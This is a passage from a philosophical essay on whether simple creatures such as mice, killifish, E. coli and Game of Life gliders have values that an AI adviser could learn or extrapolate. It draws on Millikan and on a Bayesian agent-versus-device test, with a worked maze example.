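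Even real pleasure might not satisfy the mouse's values. On Carruthers's theory, pleasure represents something as good for the animal, so the wireheaded mouse would be under an illusion. If pleasure is instead a command to have more of the same experience, the electrode would fulfil that command. If values are learned influences, a mouse that has learned to seek water, its nest and its pups has several values, and the electrode would serve none of them. It would probably just add another, which steered the mouse towards the lever. If having values requires reflection, the mouse has none to satisfy.

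Drake's argument seems to get the order wrong. To want the experience of eating a pellet rather than the pellet itself, an animal would have to distinguish the two, which seems to take more sophistication than just wanting the pellet. A mouse that never thinks about its own experiences probably just wants the pellet. We can notice that the electrode might supply the experience of eating without the eating, but it doesn't follow that the mouse only ever wanted the experience.

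This is hard to test because whatever a mouse does for the sake of something in the world also changes its experience. In 2001 Brandi Mattson, Joan Morrell and colleagues reported that about a week after giving birth, most mother rats preferred a chamber they associated with pups to one they associated with cocaine, but later they preferred the cocaine chamber. So rats don't always prefer a drug that acts strongly on the reward system, but the mothers might have been seeking the pleasure of being with their pups. It would be stronger evidence if a mother put effort into something that protected her pups when she would never find out whether it had worked. Even then, she might only be following an inborn routine.

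Another commenter objected that if bacteria became as intelligent as we are, they would presumably be horrified by wireheading. Drake replied that a more intelligent animal needn't acquire human values. That reply is fair, but it also counts against any claim to know that an improved mouse would refuse the electrode.

### The fish out of its pond

Small fish in the wild find food, avoid predators and keep to water that suits them, so an observer could easily take them for utility maximisers. As pets, they can kill themselves in many ways. Some killifish, for example, can escape a drying puddle by jumping into another one, but if they jump out of an aquarium they land on the floor and die.

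One response is to infer a fish's wants only from what it does in the conditions its species evolved in. That is a reasonable rule for animals that learn little, since selection shaped their behaviour in those conditions and we have no reason to expect it to work elsewhere. But Wentworth wants the adviser to serve a creature's values in new conditions, and it is unclear how to apply the rule there. The killifish may have wanted another pool, in which case it made a mistake and we should put it back in water, or it may only have wanted to jump when the water felt wrong, in which case it got what it wanted.

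*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, helps to explain why this is hard to settle. Millikan argues that the simplest representations describe a situation and direct a response to it at the same time. For example, a hen's food call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come. The chicks don't have to combine a belief about where the food is with a desire to eat it.

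E. coli swims in a fairly straight line and occasionally tumbles, which points it in a new direction. When the concentration of galactose around it falls, more of a protein called CheY becomes active, and this makes the cell tumble sooner. We could translate active CheY as "things are getting worse" or as "turn", and nothing in the cell seems to favour one translation over the other.

Extrapolation changes what a creature believes while keeping what it wants. We correct Fred's belief about the boxes and leave his desire for the diamond alone. But in a bacterium swimming towards D-fucose, any belief we could correct would also be an instruction to swim. If we changed the signal, we couldn't say whether we had corrected a belief or given the cell a new goal.

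Yudkowsky's method requires an animal whose knowledge and wants can vary separately, and Adams's experiment is a good test of whether they can. The rats with less training pressed the lever less once they had come to dislike the pellets, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike. The heavily trained rats kept pressing, so the chamber may have come to affect them more in the way the hen's call affects her chicks.

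Millikan could still say that the bacterium is making a mistake. On her view, what a signal represents depends on what had to be true for the response to help the creature's ancestors. Swimming up a gradient helped when it led to food, so the signal misrepresents D-fucose as food. This is a respectable theory of what signals mean. But if the adviser uses it to decide what the cell *wants*, the answer again depends on evolution, and Wentworth's reason for separating the cell's values from what evolution selects for still applies.

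### Does a glider want to move?

If bacteria are close to the limit, it would help to know what lies beyond it. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is either alive or dead. A live square survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. A pattern of five live squares called a *glider* rebuilds itself every four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

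A glider in Conway's Game of Life looks as though it is going somewhere. If we trained an AI system to help it by awarding a point whenever the glider moved forward, we would be deciding what the glider wants. An empty grid would satisfy it completely by that measure, but we could just as well award points for keeping five squares alive or for letting the glider crash.

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed a way to decide such cases in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They call something a *device* if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each kind of description is, given the behaviour:

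P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) P(agent) / P(behaviour)

Here P(behaviour) is the overall probability of the behaviour, counting both kinds of description.

Imagine a mouse in a maze with 64 places it might want to reach. We watch it at ten junctions, and each time it takes the turn towards the water. If the mouse is an agent, we assume that each of the 64 places is equally likely to be its goal and that it takes the turn towards its goal 95% of the time. The chance that it wants the water and makes all ten turns is 1/64 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.0094. If it is a device, we assume that it has a fixed turn for each junction and that every list of ten turns is equally likely. The chance of the ten turns we saw is then 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.00098.

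The agent description therefore does nearly ten times as well. If we initially thought the two were equally likely, we should now be about 91% confident that the mouse is an agent. Ten more correct turns at new junctions would raise the odds to almost 6,000 to 1, because one goal explains every turn, while the device needs a new list entry for each one.

Now suppose we watch a clockwork mouse turn left at all ten junctions. "Always turn left" is a simple rule, so we might give it a tenth of the probability we assign to devices. That is about eleven times better than a single goal that happens to lie to the left every time.

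The glider would fail this test. Conway's two rules and the positions of five squares predict everything it does. "It wants to move diagonally" predicts its path across an empty grid, but a glider that runs into a stationary block of squares doesn't steer round the block, and the collision usually destroys the glider. The laws of physics presumably predict everything a real mouse does too, but only from a description of its whole body, which would be far longer than "it goes to the water".

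E. coli is probably closer to the glider. The rule "tumble sooner when the galactose falls" is about as short as the goal "get to the galactose", and it predicts more of the cell's behaviour. Suppose a U-shaped wall stood between the cell and the sugar, with its open end facing the cell. Something that was good at reaching sugar would back out and go round, but the cell's rule would keep it near the closed end until a series of tumbles happened to free it.

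The answer depends on which devices we consider. If they include a program that finds the shortest route to the water, the device description will work as well as the agent description. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this difficulty about separating planners from rewards, and Bayes' rule doesn't remove it. We could reasonably exclude such programs by counting anything that finds routes to a goal as an agent. But the test would then show only that a creature behaves like a route-finder, and the toy car that steers towards light might pass if it could also find its way round a chair.
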